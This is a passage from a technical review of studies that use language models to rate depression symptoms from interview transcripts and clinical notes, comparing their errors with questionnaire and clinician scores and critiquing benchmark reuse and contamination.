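Rosenman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate GPT-3.5's individual answers, and explain that the participants' own answers were unavailable. No such answers exist for the 110 questions GPT-4 wrote, because nobody asked the participants those questions. Participants did answer the other 25, which come from the PHQ-8 and PCL-C. Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, used every participant's own answers to both questionnaires from the same interview collections, and later researchers have checked ratings from these interviews item by item.

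LMIQ's answers can predict the PHQ-8 total even when individual answers are wrong, partly because depressive symptoms tend to occur together. Tang and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 for the PHQ-8 items in E-DAIC, which means people who score high on one item usually score high on the others. Any answer that reflects how distressed someone is therefore helps predict the total, whatever the question was about.

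Suppose an interviewee says she wakes at three every night and has stopped seeing friends, but never mentions food. GPT-3.5 might answer 4 for poor appetite, because people who describe these problems often eat badly. That guess will be right more often than chance, and the random forest can use it. But a clinician who read the 4 as her own report of her appetite would be misled.

Lin's results support the same conclusion. Lin used a small language model to score how far each participant's statements supported or contradicted the 25 PHQ-8 and PCL-C items. The average of a person's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the PHQ-8 total in DAIC-WOZ and 0.58 in the 86 newer interviews. However, the score for a single item correlated only slightly better with the participant's answer to that item than with their answers to other items. The difference in correlation was 0.04 in DAIC-WOZ and 0.005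 in the newer interviews, so the scores reflected general distress far better than particular symptoms. LMIQ's answers may have been more specific to each symptom, because GPT-3.5 read whole transcripts while Lin's model scored short passages.

The forest also corrects for errors that are the same for everyone, as a regression would. It can use questions that don't suit the answer scale, as long as GPT-3.5's answers differ between people with high and low PHQ-8 scores. The third most important question for depression was "Do these experiences cause you distress or impair your functioning?" It belongs to a set about delusions, but GPT-3.5 received it in a separate session, where "these experiences" could refer to anything in the interview. The answer probably measured general distress.

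Other studies show that language models will answer for a person whether or not the interview contains the information. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) reports that models filled gaps in the interview with a story that fitted the interviewee's style. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) compared impersonated answers with real ones. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. GPT-5, answering as the interviewee from the transcript, matched 40.0% of their choices, compared with 39.2% without any information about the person and 40.7% for always choosing the most common answer. The transcripts did improve its predictions of participants' Myers-Briggs types, from 33% to 54% correct.

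These figures can't be applied directly to LMIQ, because choices in a dilemma are harder to infer from an interview than sleep trouble is. But a 16-minute conversation about someone's life is unlikely to touch on rituals, delusions, reckless driving and fear of crowds, and LMIQ's questionnaires cover all of them. The prompt gave the model no way to answer that a subject hadn't come up. With that option, Rosenman and colleagues could have counted how many of the 135 answers rested on something the participant had said, and tested whether the random forest did worse without the rest.

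## Twenty-three rated features and a linear regression on interview transcripts

LMIQ turns 135 answers into a score through hundreds of decision trees, so a clinician can't easily see which answers produced a prediction. *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) uses only 23 ratings and a linear regression, which has one weight per rating. A language model rates the interview on narrow questions, such as how much trouble with sleep the person describes. Lee and colleagues also compared some ratings with the participants' own questionnaire answers, which Rosenman and colleagues had not done for LMIQ.

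### The ratings and the regression

The rater is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. For each question, it receives the whole transcript, including Ellie's turns, and returns one number from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("extremely"). It rates the participant from an outside reader's perspective, whereas LMIQ's model answered as if it were the participant.

| Group | Questions | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
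| Clinical symptoms | 8 | the PHQ-8 items | how much the participant expresses feeling tired |
| Language patterns | 5 | research on language and depression | how negative the participant's sentiment is |
| Cognitive distortions | 10 | the Cognitive Distortions Scale | how far the participant expects the worst without good evidence |

Cognitive distortions are habits of thought common in depression, such as taking one failed exam as a sign that all the others will go badly.

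Unlike the PHQ-8 items, Lee and colleagues' symptom questions have no two-week limit. Someone who talks at length about being depressed ten years ago could therefore get high ratings but a PHQ-8 total near zero.

The regression converts the ratings into a predicted PHQ-8 total:

predicted total = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₂₃z₂₃

Here z is the number of standard deviations a rating is above or below the training average, b₀ is the average total in the training group, and the other b's are the weights. If the sleep ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 2.5, a rating of 9 has a z of 2, and a weight of 0.8 would add 1.6 points to the prediction.

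Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on 140 people from the training and development parts of DAIC-WOZ, and tested them on 46 people from its test part. They left out three interviews whose transcripts lacked Ellie's questions. A second test used the 86 newer interviews, in which software controlled Ellie. The supplied transcripts had many errors, so the researchers transcribed these recordings again with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and corrected the results by hand. The people in the newer interviews were older than the training group (46 on average, against 38), and a smaller share were women (22%, against 44%).

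### Prediction errors

The table gives the mean absolute error in PHQ-8 points for regressions with different inputs. The last column covers the 56 newer interviews that make up the official E-DAIC test set. A dash marks a combination that Lee and colleagues did not report.

| Input to the regression | 46 DAIC-WOZ interviews | 86 newer interviews | 56 of the 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 ratings | 2.91 | 2.86 | 3.07 |
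| 8 symptom ratings | 2.97 | – | 3.14 |
| 5 language ratings | 3.40 | – | 3.96 |
| 10 distortion ratings | 3.60 | – | 4.01 |
| One rating of overall severity | 3.51 | 3.87 | – |
| 10 ratings on irrelevant topics | 5.12 | 5.45 | – |

If errors are roughly normal, an MAE near 3 on 46 people has a standard error of about 0.3. The MAE of 2.91 is lower than LMIQ's 3.46 on DAIC-WOZ, and it barely changed on interviews the regression had never seen. That small change is good evidence that the weights still work when software controls the virtual interviewer instead of a human operator, although the same laboratory ran both sets of interviews with the same virtual interviewer.

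The irrelevant questions, on topics such as politics, music and food, did about as badly as having no information. For comparison, Tang and colleagues trained models on sound alone that predicted close to the training average for everyone, and these had an error of 5.38 on the 56 official test interviews. The control rules out that any ten ratings would work, but it doesn't show that the ratings have to be about symptoms. The five language questions reached an error of 3.40 on the DAIC-WOZ test, although none of them names a symptom of depression. Two of them ask only how positive and how negative the person sounds.

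Lee and colleagues suggest that the language and distortion ratings may carry information beyond the symptoms. Adding those 15 ratings to the eight symptom ratings lowered the error by 0.06 on one test and 0.07 on the other, far less than the standard error, so the symptom ratings alone did about as well.

### How well the symptom ratings match the questionnaire items

For each symptom, Lee and colleagues correlated Llama's rating with the participant's own answer to the matching PHQ-8 item among the 140 training participants. Seven of the eight correlations were statistically significant. The exception was psychomotor change (moving or speaking slowly, or being restless), which is rarely evident from a transcript. Three of the four language ratings they could check also correlated with word counts from LIWC, a standard text-analysis program.

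With 140 people, a correlation of about 0.17 is enough to be statistically significant, but it accounts for only 3% of the variation in people's answers. Significance alone is therefore evidence of no more than a weak link for each of the seven symptoms.

Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025) measured item-level accuracy more directly in *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*. They had seven models score the PHQ-8 items from 0 to 3 in 100 DAIC-WOZ interviews. GPT-4o was the most accurate, matching the participant's exact answer 48.9% of the time, but its Matthews correlation, for which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.23. Its best item was psychomotor change, at 72%, but about three-quarters of E-DAIC participants answer 0 to that item, so a rater who always answered 0 would do about as well. Even SIGMA, which was trained on participants' item scores,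 matched the exact answer for only 36% of people on tiredness and 65% on low mood, though it was usually within one point.

Like LMIQ's answers, the ratings may reflect general distress more than particular symptoms. Lee and colleagues did not report whether each rating correlates more strongly with its own item than with the other seven, but they have published all their ratings and weights, so anyone with access to the DAIC-WOZ item scores could check.

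### Correlated features and structure coefficients

A regression weight gives the change in the prediction when one rating rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Weights are hard to interpret when ratings nearly always rise together, as low mood and a negative tone do. The training data then contain little information about each rating's separate effect, so small chance differences in the data determine how the regression divides the weight between them.

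As an example, take two ratings, low mood and negative tone, with a correlation of 0.9. In training group A, low mood is slightly more closely related to the PHQ-8 total, and in group B negative tone is. With two standardised ratings, the weight for the first is

b₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂ × r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the ratings' correlations with the total and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. For low mood in group A this is (0.62 − 0.9 × 0.58) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.52.

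| | A: low mood | A: negative tone | B: low mood | B: negative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with PHQ-8 total | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Regression weight | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Structure coefficient | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Two groups of 140 people could differ by chance as much as groups A and B do. Judged by the weights alone, low mood would seem to matter four times as much as tone in group A, and tone four times as much as low mood in group B.

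A structure coefficient is the correlation between one rating and the model's prediction. In the example it stays high for both ratings in both groups, as it should, since either rating would be enough. Lee and colleagues calculated it for all 23 ratings over the 132 test participants. The strongest were 0.89 for depressed mood, 0.83 for negative sentiment, 0.82 for sleep trouble, −0.82 for positive sentiment and 0.82 for "mental filter", the habit of dwelling on negative details. The coefficients were significant for all ratings except appetite, self-focused language, and the ability to tell similar emotions apart.

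Structure coefficients can't show which ratings improve the regression's predictions. A rating with zero weight would still have a high structure coefficient if it rose and fell with the others, so mental filter could have a coefficient of 0.82 and still add no predictive information beyond the symptom ratings.

This limits how much the method can explain to a clinician. Lee and colleagues argue that each prediction can be broken down into contributions from the separate ratings, but each contribution is a rating multiplied by its weight, and the weights are unstable. Someone who is one standard deviation above average on both mood and tone gets the same prediction from groups A and B, about 0.6 standard deviations above average, but the explanation would be mostly mood in one case and mostly tone in the other. The clinician can still check the ratings against the transcript.

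The self-focus rating could cause a different problem. Llama gave 137 of the 140 training participants an 8. If the other three were one point away, the standard deviation would be about 0.15, and a new person rated 7 would be nearly seven standard deviations below average. Even with a small weight, that one rating would noticeably change the person's prediction.

### Robustness checks

Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with three changes to the rating step.

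| Rating step | 46 DAIC-WOZ interviews | 86 newer interviews | 56 of the 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.91 | 2.86 | 3.07 |
| Random sampling, ten runs | 2.85–3.45 | 2.98–3.59 | 3.24–3.85 |
| Reworded prompt | 3.22 | 3.31 | 3.36 |
| Medical model | 2.59 | 3.29 | 3.45 |

In the published version, Llama always gives its most probable answer. With random sampling, it sometimes gives a less probable one, so repeated runs differ. On the newer interviews, all ten sampled runs had a larger error than the published one. Lee and colleagues note that every run still beat earlier text-based models. The worst run beat the best of them by only 0.01, with an error of 3.45 against 3.46 on the DAIC-WOZ test and 3.85 against 3.86 on the 56 official test interviews.

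The language model itself wrote the one reworded version of the prompt. With that version, the error on the 86 newer interviews rose by 0.45, or about 16%. Lee and colleagues call these results comparable to the originals. They are, compared with the 5.45 from irrelevant questions, but researchers in this field also report improvements of about 0.45 as advances.

The medical model, Med42, is a version of Llama 3 70B further trained on clinical data. It had the lowest error on the DAIC-WOZ test but a higher error than the general model on the newer interviews. Lee and colleagues conclude that a general model transfers better. Differences of 0.3 to 0.4 on samples this small are weak support for that, but a researcher who picked a model by its DAIC-WOZ result would have picked the one that did worse on the newer interviews.

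They also tried replacing the linear regression with a non-linear method or with a combination of three regressions, one for each group of ratings. Neither did better, which suggests that a more complex second stage wouldn't help with 140 training participants.

The checks show that the method beats an uninformative prediction under modest changes, but they give little evidence about larger ones. Lee and colleagues used two language models from the Llama family, tried one rewording, and did not change the answer scale or refit the regression on a different 140 people. Lin later varied prompts and models much more widely on the same interviews. Ellie's questions could also cause errors, since they stay in the transcript and may hint at who is depressed.

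### Direct scoring or two stages

Asking a language model for a severity score takes one request and no training data, so the extra steps of the two-stage method need justification. In that method, the model answers many questions instead of one, and a regression then corrects the result. Different studies test these two changes separately.

Lee and colleagues tested whether asking several questions helps by comparing their method with a direct version, in which Llama gave a single rating from 0 to 10 for the overall severity of the participant's depressive symptoms. Both versions used a regression to convert ratings into PHQ-8 points. On the 46 DAIC-WOZ interviews, the direct version's error was 0.60 higher (3.51 against 2.91), which is less than two standard errors if the two methods' errors have a correlation of about 0.5. On the 86 newer interviews it was 1.01 higher, more than three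 standard errors, so asking several questions very probably helps. One reason may be that mistakes in separate ratings partly cancel out.

*HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) tests the second. Its system divides the work among several copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The first step finds the parts of the interview that bear on each PHQ-8 item. Four "specialists" then score groups of related items, and another step checks the scores and can send them back for one revision. Finally, eight regressions fitted on 219 people correct the item scores. The table gives results for the 56 official test interviews, including how many people above the PHQ-8 threshold of 10 each version found. The counts are calculated from the paper's accuracy and F1 figures.

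| Version | MAE | Found, of 21 | False alarms, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B scores the eight items directly | 4.54 | 7 | 1 |
| HiMA-MDD without the regressions | 3.96 | 14 | 4 |
| HiMA-MDD with the regressions | 3.41 | 13 | 1 |

The regressions lowered the mean absolute error (MAE) by 0.55, almost as much as all the specialists and checks did. Only the full system had a significantly lower MAE than direct scoring (p = 0.01, against p = 0.13 without the regressions). The regressions removed false alarms but found no additional cases. Lee and colleagues report errors in points but no detection rate, so it is unclear how many positive screens their method would miss.

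The specialists may also help less on other interviews. On 35 DAIC-WOZ development interviews, HiMA-MDD without the regressions had an error of 3.97, compared with 3.91 for direct scoring, although it was much better at classifying people as screening positive or negative.

Direct scoring sometimes works well. *Reading between the Lines* (Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 154 German-speaking people, 74 years old on average, who were being assessed for dementia. Experts had placed each person on a seven-stage depression scale, and three open models rated the transcripts using the same stage definitions. The lowest error was 0.60 of a stage. Rating features first and fitting a regression to them helped mainly with dementia, where the lowest error fell from 1.11 to 0.78 stages. Direct scoring may have worked well for depression because the models and the experts applied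 the same written definitions. In the DAIC interviews, the model has to predict how people filled in a form about the past two weeks, and a regression can learn from data how to convert ratings into form scores.

### Results on the official E-DAIC test

Lee and colleagues' error of 3.07 is comparable only with other results on the same 56 official test interviews. Their error of 2.86 on all 86 newer interviews implies an error of about 2.5 on the 30 outside the official test, so the choice of interviews alone can change the error by half a point.

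| System | MAE on the 56 interviews |
|---|---|
| 23 ratings and a regression, as published | 3.07 |
| SIGMA, all inputs | 3.30 |
| SIGMA, transcript only | 3.36 |
| 23 ratings and a regression, reworded prompt | 3.36 |
| HiMA-MDD with regressions | 3.41 |

The SIGMA and HiMA-MDD papers both appeared later in 2026 than Lee and colleagues' 23-rating method, and both present their results as the best so far. Neither cites Lee and colleagues, who published a lower error than either. But the difference from SIGMA is 0.23, each of the two figures has a standard error of about 0.3, and rewording the prompt would have raised the method's error above SIGMA's.

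The systems also differed in their transcripts and training data. Lee and colleagues used transcripts that people had corrected by hand, and fitted their regression on 140 interviews with a human operator. SIGMA used automatic transcripts and learned from 163 interviews, with 56 more for choosing settings. HiMA-MDD's regressions were fitted on all 219. We can't tell from the table which method is best, but several quite different ones now come within about 3 to 3.5 points of the questionnaire total.

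### Repeated use of the same interviews

*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a systematic review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates for language-based depression detection came from DAIC or collections derived from it. To test whether the official test set can rank systems reliably, Ishikawa and Duke built 96 versions of a depression classifier. They ranked the versions once by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set and once by performance on the 56 people in it.

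The best version in cross-validation came twentieth on the official test, the winner on the official test was forty-first in cross-validation, and no version made the top three in both. Ishikawa and Duke also resampled the 56 test participants with replacement and ranked the systems again each time. The original winner came first in only 32% of the samples. These results are for yes-or-no classification, but MAE on the same 56 people is also affected by the small sample size.

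Comparing many systems on one small test also makes the best of them look better than it is. Suppose 20 systems are equally good, each with a true error of 3.5 points. On 56 people, each measured error would have a standard error of about 0.35. Even if half of the variance were common to all the systems, because some groups of 56 are harder to predict than others, the luckiest of the 20 would on average have a measured error of about 3.0. Tang and colleagues list 20 earlier E-DAIC systems, and SIGMA's lead over the lowest MAE among them is 0.46. A lead of this size can therefore arise by chance, though SIGMA's may not have, and averaging over five training runs makes its figure more reliable than one from a single run.

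Researchers can also unintentionally fit their method to a test set. If they try several prompts and report the one with the lowest test error, they have partly fitted the prompt to those 56 people. Lee and colleagues avoided one form of this by keeping all 23 ratings, including the three that were uninformative on the test data. They note that dropping those three afterwards would have biased the result.

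Ishikawa and Duke recommend holding out one participant at a time and training on everyone else, so that all 275 people serve as test cases. Their best classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.723 this way, which they describe as lower than the optimistic results on the official split. Using all 275 people reduces the noise, but the test still covers only one laboratory's interviews with one virtual interviewer. Two public systems that score about 0.95 on their own Chinese and Italian interview collections did substantially worse when Ishikawa and Duke tested them on other collections without retraining.

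## Symptom ratings compared with clinicians' ratings

Participants in the DAIC interviews filled in the questionnaire themselves. Other research groups have compared language models' ratings with those of clinicians who interviewed patients and judged each symptom. Most of these groups use the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), a common outcome measure in antidepressant trials.

On the MADRS, a clinician rates ten symptoms from 0 to 6: apparent sadness (what the clinician sees), reported sadness (what the patient says), inner tension, reduced sleep, reduced appetite, trouble concentrating, lassitude (difficulty getting started), inability to feel, pessimistic thoughts and suicidal thoughts. The even scores have written descriptions (2 is mild, 4 moderate and 6 severe), and the odd scores fall in between. Totals run from 0 to 60, and depression counts as mild from 7, moderate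 from 20 and severe from 35. The clinician asks follow-up questions and judges how severe each symptom is, whereas people filling in the PHQ report how often each symptom bothered them.

### Errors on each of the ten symptoms

*LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 open models on 541 recorded MADRS interviews with 277 adult psychiatric inpatients. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model split each transcript into passages, one per symptom. Each tested model then rated each symptom in a separate prompt, which contained the passage, the symptom's definition, descriptions of the scores and a few annotated examples.

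In *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model, a German version of BERT with 110 million parameters. Their 65 interviews came from 44 people in Zurich with current or past suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 21 of whom gave a second interview four to five weeks after the first. Some scores were rare, so the researchers wrote 61 more interviews, partly with ChatGPT, to add examples of those scores. They corrected the transcripts and divided them into passages by hand.

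The table gives the mean absolute error per symptom, in points on the 0–6 scale. Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest average error of the 25 open models. The "one score" columns show the error from giving every patient the same score. That score is the median for the inpatients, calculated from the published counts of each score, and the mean for Zurich.

| Symptom | Inpatients: one score | Inpatients: Qwen 2.5 72B | Zurich: one score | Zurich: fine-tuned BERT |
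|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent sadness | 1.46 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Reported sadness | 1.52 | 0.77 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Inner tension | 1.22 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Reduced sleep | 1.47 | 0.92 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Reduced appetite | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Trouble concentrating | 1.65 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Lassitude | 1.34 | 0.71 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Inability to feel | 1.43 | 0.89 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Pessimistic thoughts | 1.40 | 0.65 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
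| Suicidal thoughts | 1.53 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Kebe and colleagues found the smallest errors on appetite, which they attribute to the symptom being concrete. But 68% of the inpatients scored 0 on appetite, so predicting 0 for everyone would also have been close. Compared with a constant score, Qwen reduced the error most on suicidal thoughts (62%) and least on apparent sadness (36%), sleep (37%) and inability to feel (38%).

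The fine-tuned BERT halved the average error in Zurich, from 1.70 to 0.83. Its predictions matched the clinicians' score exactly for 35% to 49% of passages, depending on the symptom, and were within one point for 79% to 88%. Weber and colleagues also report 75% fewer errors larger than one point, but the comparison is with an untrained BERT that always answered 0.

The Zurich test was probably easier than real use. Almost half of the interviews were invented, and the test included invented interviews as well as real ones. A patient's first interview could be in the training data and the second in the test data. The invented interviews also spread the scores almost evenly from 0 to 6, so giving every interview the same score does badly. If every score were equally common, always answering 3 would be wrong by 1.7 points on average, which is the error in the Zurich column. Real patients' scores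 cluster more, as the inpatients' do, so the model's advantage over a constant score would probably shrink.

A hospital could still use a model of this size to draft ratings for a clinician to check. Weber and colleagues trained and ran their model on two consumer graphics cards, so no patient data had to leave the building.

### Symptoms that a transcript doesn't show

Clinicians judge apparent sadness from the patient's face, posture and voice. Kebe and colleagues' interviewers also asked patients what others said about their appearance, but the models still did poorly on this item. Weber and colleagues left this item out. In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) used the Hamilton scales, an older pair of clinician-rated scales for depression and anxiety, but excluded the items on slowed movement, agitation and behaviour during the interview so that the model would not guess at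 things the text can't contain.

Another solution is to let the model answer that it can't tell, which LMIQ's prompt did not allow. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* gave ten models the transcripts of three simulated interviews and a list of 100 symptoms, with "not assessable" as a possible answer. It compared them with 108 early-career clinicians who watched the full recordings, and an expert panel supplied the correct answers. For the simulated patient with depression, GPT-5.1 was right on 81% of the symptoms and the average clinician on 79%. Clinicians tended to see symptoms that the experts did not. The models were more cautious and chose "not assessable" for 19.4% of the symptoms that a reader could judge from text, against 11.4% for the clinicians. The study had only one simulated case of depression, so the near-tie is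 weak evidence about other patients.

Patients do talk about sleep, but all five models in ADAPTS rated insomnia too high. So did ChatGPT-4o in *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, a pilot study with ten simulated patients, although its total scores agreed closely with the experts'. GPT-4 had also done worst on sleep in DepreSym. One likely reason is that rating scales don't count sleep loss from every cause. Vail and colleagues tested a longer prompt with conventions from clinicians' notes, such as ignoring insomnia with a clear outside cause. Total errors fell for two of the five models and rose for the other three.

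### From ten ratings to a total

As with LMIQ, rating the symptoms separately and adding them up worked better than asking for the total. Qwen 2.5 72B had an error of 5.53 points on the 60-point total when it read the whole interview and gave one number, and 3.80 when it rated each symptom. Llama 4 Scout's error fell from 5.75 to 3.70. The gap was far larger for some models that write out their reasoning first, one of which had an error of 50 points when asked for the total. Kebe and colleagues attribute part of the gap to unusable answers, which they counted as errors of 60 points.

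Qwen's average error per symptom was 0.74 points. If all ten errors for each patient had been in the same direction, the total would have been off by 7.4 points, and if they had been independent, by about 2.3. The total was actually off by 3.8 points, so errors on different symptoms partly cancel, but the model probably rates some patients too high or too low across several symptoms.

Kebe and colleagues call an average error below 6 points clinically acceptable, a threshold they took from research on how much change in a patient's score matters. Even with an average error of 3.8, about one patient in five would have an error above 6 points if errors are roughly normal and centred on zero. Errors were larger for more severely ill patients.

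Kebe and colleagues also tested the totals for screening, by checking how well they identified patients who scored 20 or above, the start of moderate depression. The better models reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.88. Half of these inpatients were above the threshold, so flagging everyone would have given an F1 of 0.66. If a service screened the public, a far smaller share of the people it flagged would be true cases.

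In *The MADRS Pipeline*, Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of prompting with training a model. They work at Clario, a company that supports drug trials, and had 1,602 trial interviews of about 40 minutes each. The clinician who held each interview rated the patient, and a team of reviewers then listened to the recording and scored it again. Fodor and colleagues used the reviewers' scores as the criterion. They trained RoBERTa, a small model similar to BERT, on 1,100 interviews and tested it on 251 interviews with different patients.

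| Model | Error on the total (points) | Ratings within one point | Rank correlation of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained | 2.96 | 90% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 4.04 | 81% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 4.08 | 81% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 4.13 | 81% | 0.85 |

The prompted models ranked patients almost as well as RoBERTa, but their scores were about a point further from the reviewers'. GPT-4.1 ranked patients better than RoBERTa on most individual symptoms, though its scores were further off. It seems to separate more severe from less severe cases but use the 0–6 scale differently from the reviewers. RoBERTa ranked patients better only on apparent sadness and, by a wider margin, suicidal thoughts. Fodor and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1's safety training makes it cautious about suicide, but they did not test this.

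Vail and colleagues found the same pattern in 204 interviews. They measured agreement between raters with two versions of the intraclass correlation, one that ignores a constant difference between raters and one that penalises it. For Llama 4 Scout on the Hamilton depression scale, the first was 0.84 and the second 0.74, so part of the disagreement was a constant offset. A service with some clinician-rated interviews could use them to fit a regression that corrects this offset.

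Nearly all the interviews in these studies went through the rating scale question by question. According to *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), this inflates agreement.

### How far clinicians agree with one another

A model can't be expected to match a clinician more closely than a second clinician would, but the studies provide little data on how closely two clinicians agree. Kebe and colleagues had one research assistant rate each interview. Before working alone, the assistants had to reach a kappa of at least 0.80 on each symptom in separate practice interviews. In the Zurich study, two people rated each interview and agreed on a joint score if they differed by more than one point on a symptom or four on the total. The researchers did not consistently keep the original scores, so they couldn't calculate agreement. They cite earlier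 research that found intraclass correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 per symptom.

Vail and colleagues' raters trained until their intraclass correlation reached 0.8. The reference score was the median of at least two raters' scores for 121 of the interviews and one person's rating for the other 83. A senior clinician then re-rated the interviews on which model and human disagreed most, without seeing the earlier scores. Over these interviews, the model's ratings differed from the clinician's by 22 points in total, and the original human ratings differed by 26. Vail and colleagues suggest that the model could correct human outliers, but a four-point difference over a few selected interviews is weak evidence.

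Fodor and colleagues tested that idea on more data. Reviewers had checked 610 interviews and found the clinician's ratings faulty in 60. The team used a classifier to look for the faulty ratings by comparing the clinician's scores with a second set of scores. The table gives averages over ten tests, each with 305 interviews, about 30 of which had faulty ratings.

| Second set of scores | Interviews flagged | Of these, faulty |
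|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' | 36 | 24 |
| RoBERTa's | 44 | 8 |

Flagging 44 interviews at random would have found about four of the faulty ones. The reviewers' scores had an advantage because the reviewers had used the same score differences to decide which interviews were faulty. Even so, a model whose totals are off by three points on average is a poor check on trained clinicians. It would be more useful where nobody has rated the patient yet.

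### Symptoms in the notes of adolescents

Ignashina, Bondaronek and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors*, looked for symptoms in clinicians' notes from the health records of patients aged 15 to 17 at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. Such records often lack questionnaire scores. Among 24,890 patients aged 6 to 24, 57% had completed a full PHQ-9 once and 23% had done so twice. Some patients admitted after a suicide attempt had scored low on the item about suicidal thoughts, perhaps because the thoughts had been intense but brief.

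Ignashina and colleagues defined 16 symptom categories, such as "not going to school" and "low appetite", from the Beck inventory and the PHQ-9. They used 85 notes from 22 patients. Two annotators labelled 15 of the notes together, and one of them then labelled the rest. In a later check of 30 notes, two annotators disagreed on 10 of about 300 sentences, so raw agreement was 96.7%. The researchers did not report kappa, and they say several experts still need to check the labels.

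Three models, used without further training, then answered whether each note showed each symptom.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 small | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

When a patient had one symptom, Llama tended to infer others, such as overeating from sadness. It also inferred sadness from a message about delayed laboratory results. The three models received different prompts and different amounts of each note, so the table doesn't show which is best in general. Only four notes mentioned suicidal thoughts and two mentioned irritability, so the scores for some symptoms depend on very few notes.

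In the intended screen, the model picks out passages that bear on the PHQ-9 questions, and a clinician reads them and decides. Ignashina and colleagues did not test this with clinicians. Instead, they had FLAN-T5 label the notes of 924 patients, half with a depression diagnosis and half without, matched by age and sex. They represented each patient by 16 numbers, each the share of notes that showed a given symptom, much like DORIS's symptom feature. The best downstream model had an AUC of 0.71, a precision of 0.78 and a sensitivity of 0.52.

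The article doesn't report the model's specificity, but the other figures imply it was about 86%. With 462 people in each group, the model found about 238 of the depressed patients and wrongly flagged about 66 of the others. Ignashina and colleagues cite an estimate that 8% of adolescents have major depression. Among 1,000 adolescents at that rate, the model would find 41 of the 80 who are depressed and wrongly flag about 130 others.

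Even these figures may be too favourable. The depressed patients' notes came from the two weeks around a PHQ-9, when staff were already asking about depression, and some notes contained the PHQ-9 score. A high score led the models to mark every symptom as present. The comparison model, which used only the latest note, was a weak baseline, with a precision of 0.43 in a sample where half the patients were depressed. A clinic could use such a model to find relevant passages in a long record, but a sensitivity of 0.52 is too low for deciding which patients need further assessment.

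### Tests in care

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a symptom-labelling method prospectively in routine care. Such a study would label new patients' interviews or notes as they arrive, show clinicians the labels, and measure whether the clinicians find more people with depression or treat them sooner. The studies above all applied models to existing interviews and notes.

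*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider field, also found few studies that followed people over time. Most of its 18 studies, published by May 2025, assessed people only once. Of the two that followed people for longer, one gave 34 people a chatbot with standard questionnaires for a month. The other, with 467 people, found that ChatGPT's ratings of the sentiment in their written answers helped predict their depression scores three weeks later.

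The closest work is in drug trials. Deliberate, the company behind ADAPTS, is developing a tool that estimates Hamilton scores from video interviews. Its chief executive, Aafjes, described a randomised trial with 120 US adults with major depression in a February 2026 presentation, *Qualification of Depression and Anxiety AI-COA through ISTAND*. A person and an AI system each interview every participant, in random order, to test whether the AI interview is about as good. He expected results in the first quarter of 2026, but none seem to have been published. A second study, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Validate the Temporal Stability and Responsiveness of AI-COA® for Depression and Anxiety*, will follow 150 adults for 12 weeks after they start a new treatment and compare the tool's ratings with clinicians'.

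The FDA, the US drug regulator, has accepted the tool into a pilot programme for new kinds of measurement. Acceptance is the first of three steps towards approval for use in drug trials. Both studies enrol only people who already have symptoms above a set level, so they can't show how many healthy people the tool would wrongly flag in screening. Because the tool also uses facial and vocal signals, good results would not show that ratings from a transcript alone are accurate enough.

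## Interview questions that inflate accuracy

A model that rates a MADRS transcript reads the same answers that the clinician scored. If a patient plays down her insomnia, both score it too low and still agree. This problem, called criterion contamination, affects LlaMADRS and most of the other comparisons with clinicians, because the clinician's scores came from the same conversation as the model's. Interviewers also choose follow-up questions based on what people have just told them, so a classifier can learn who is depressed from the interviewer's half of the transcript.

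### The same students in two interviews

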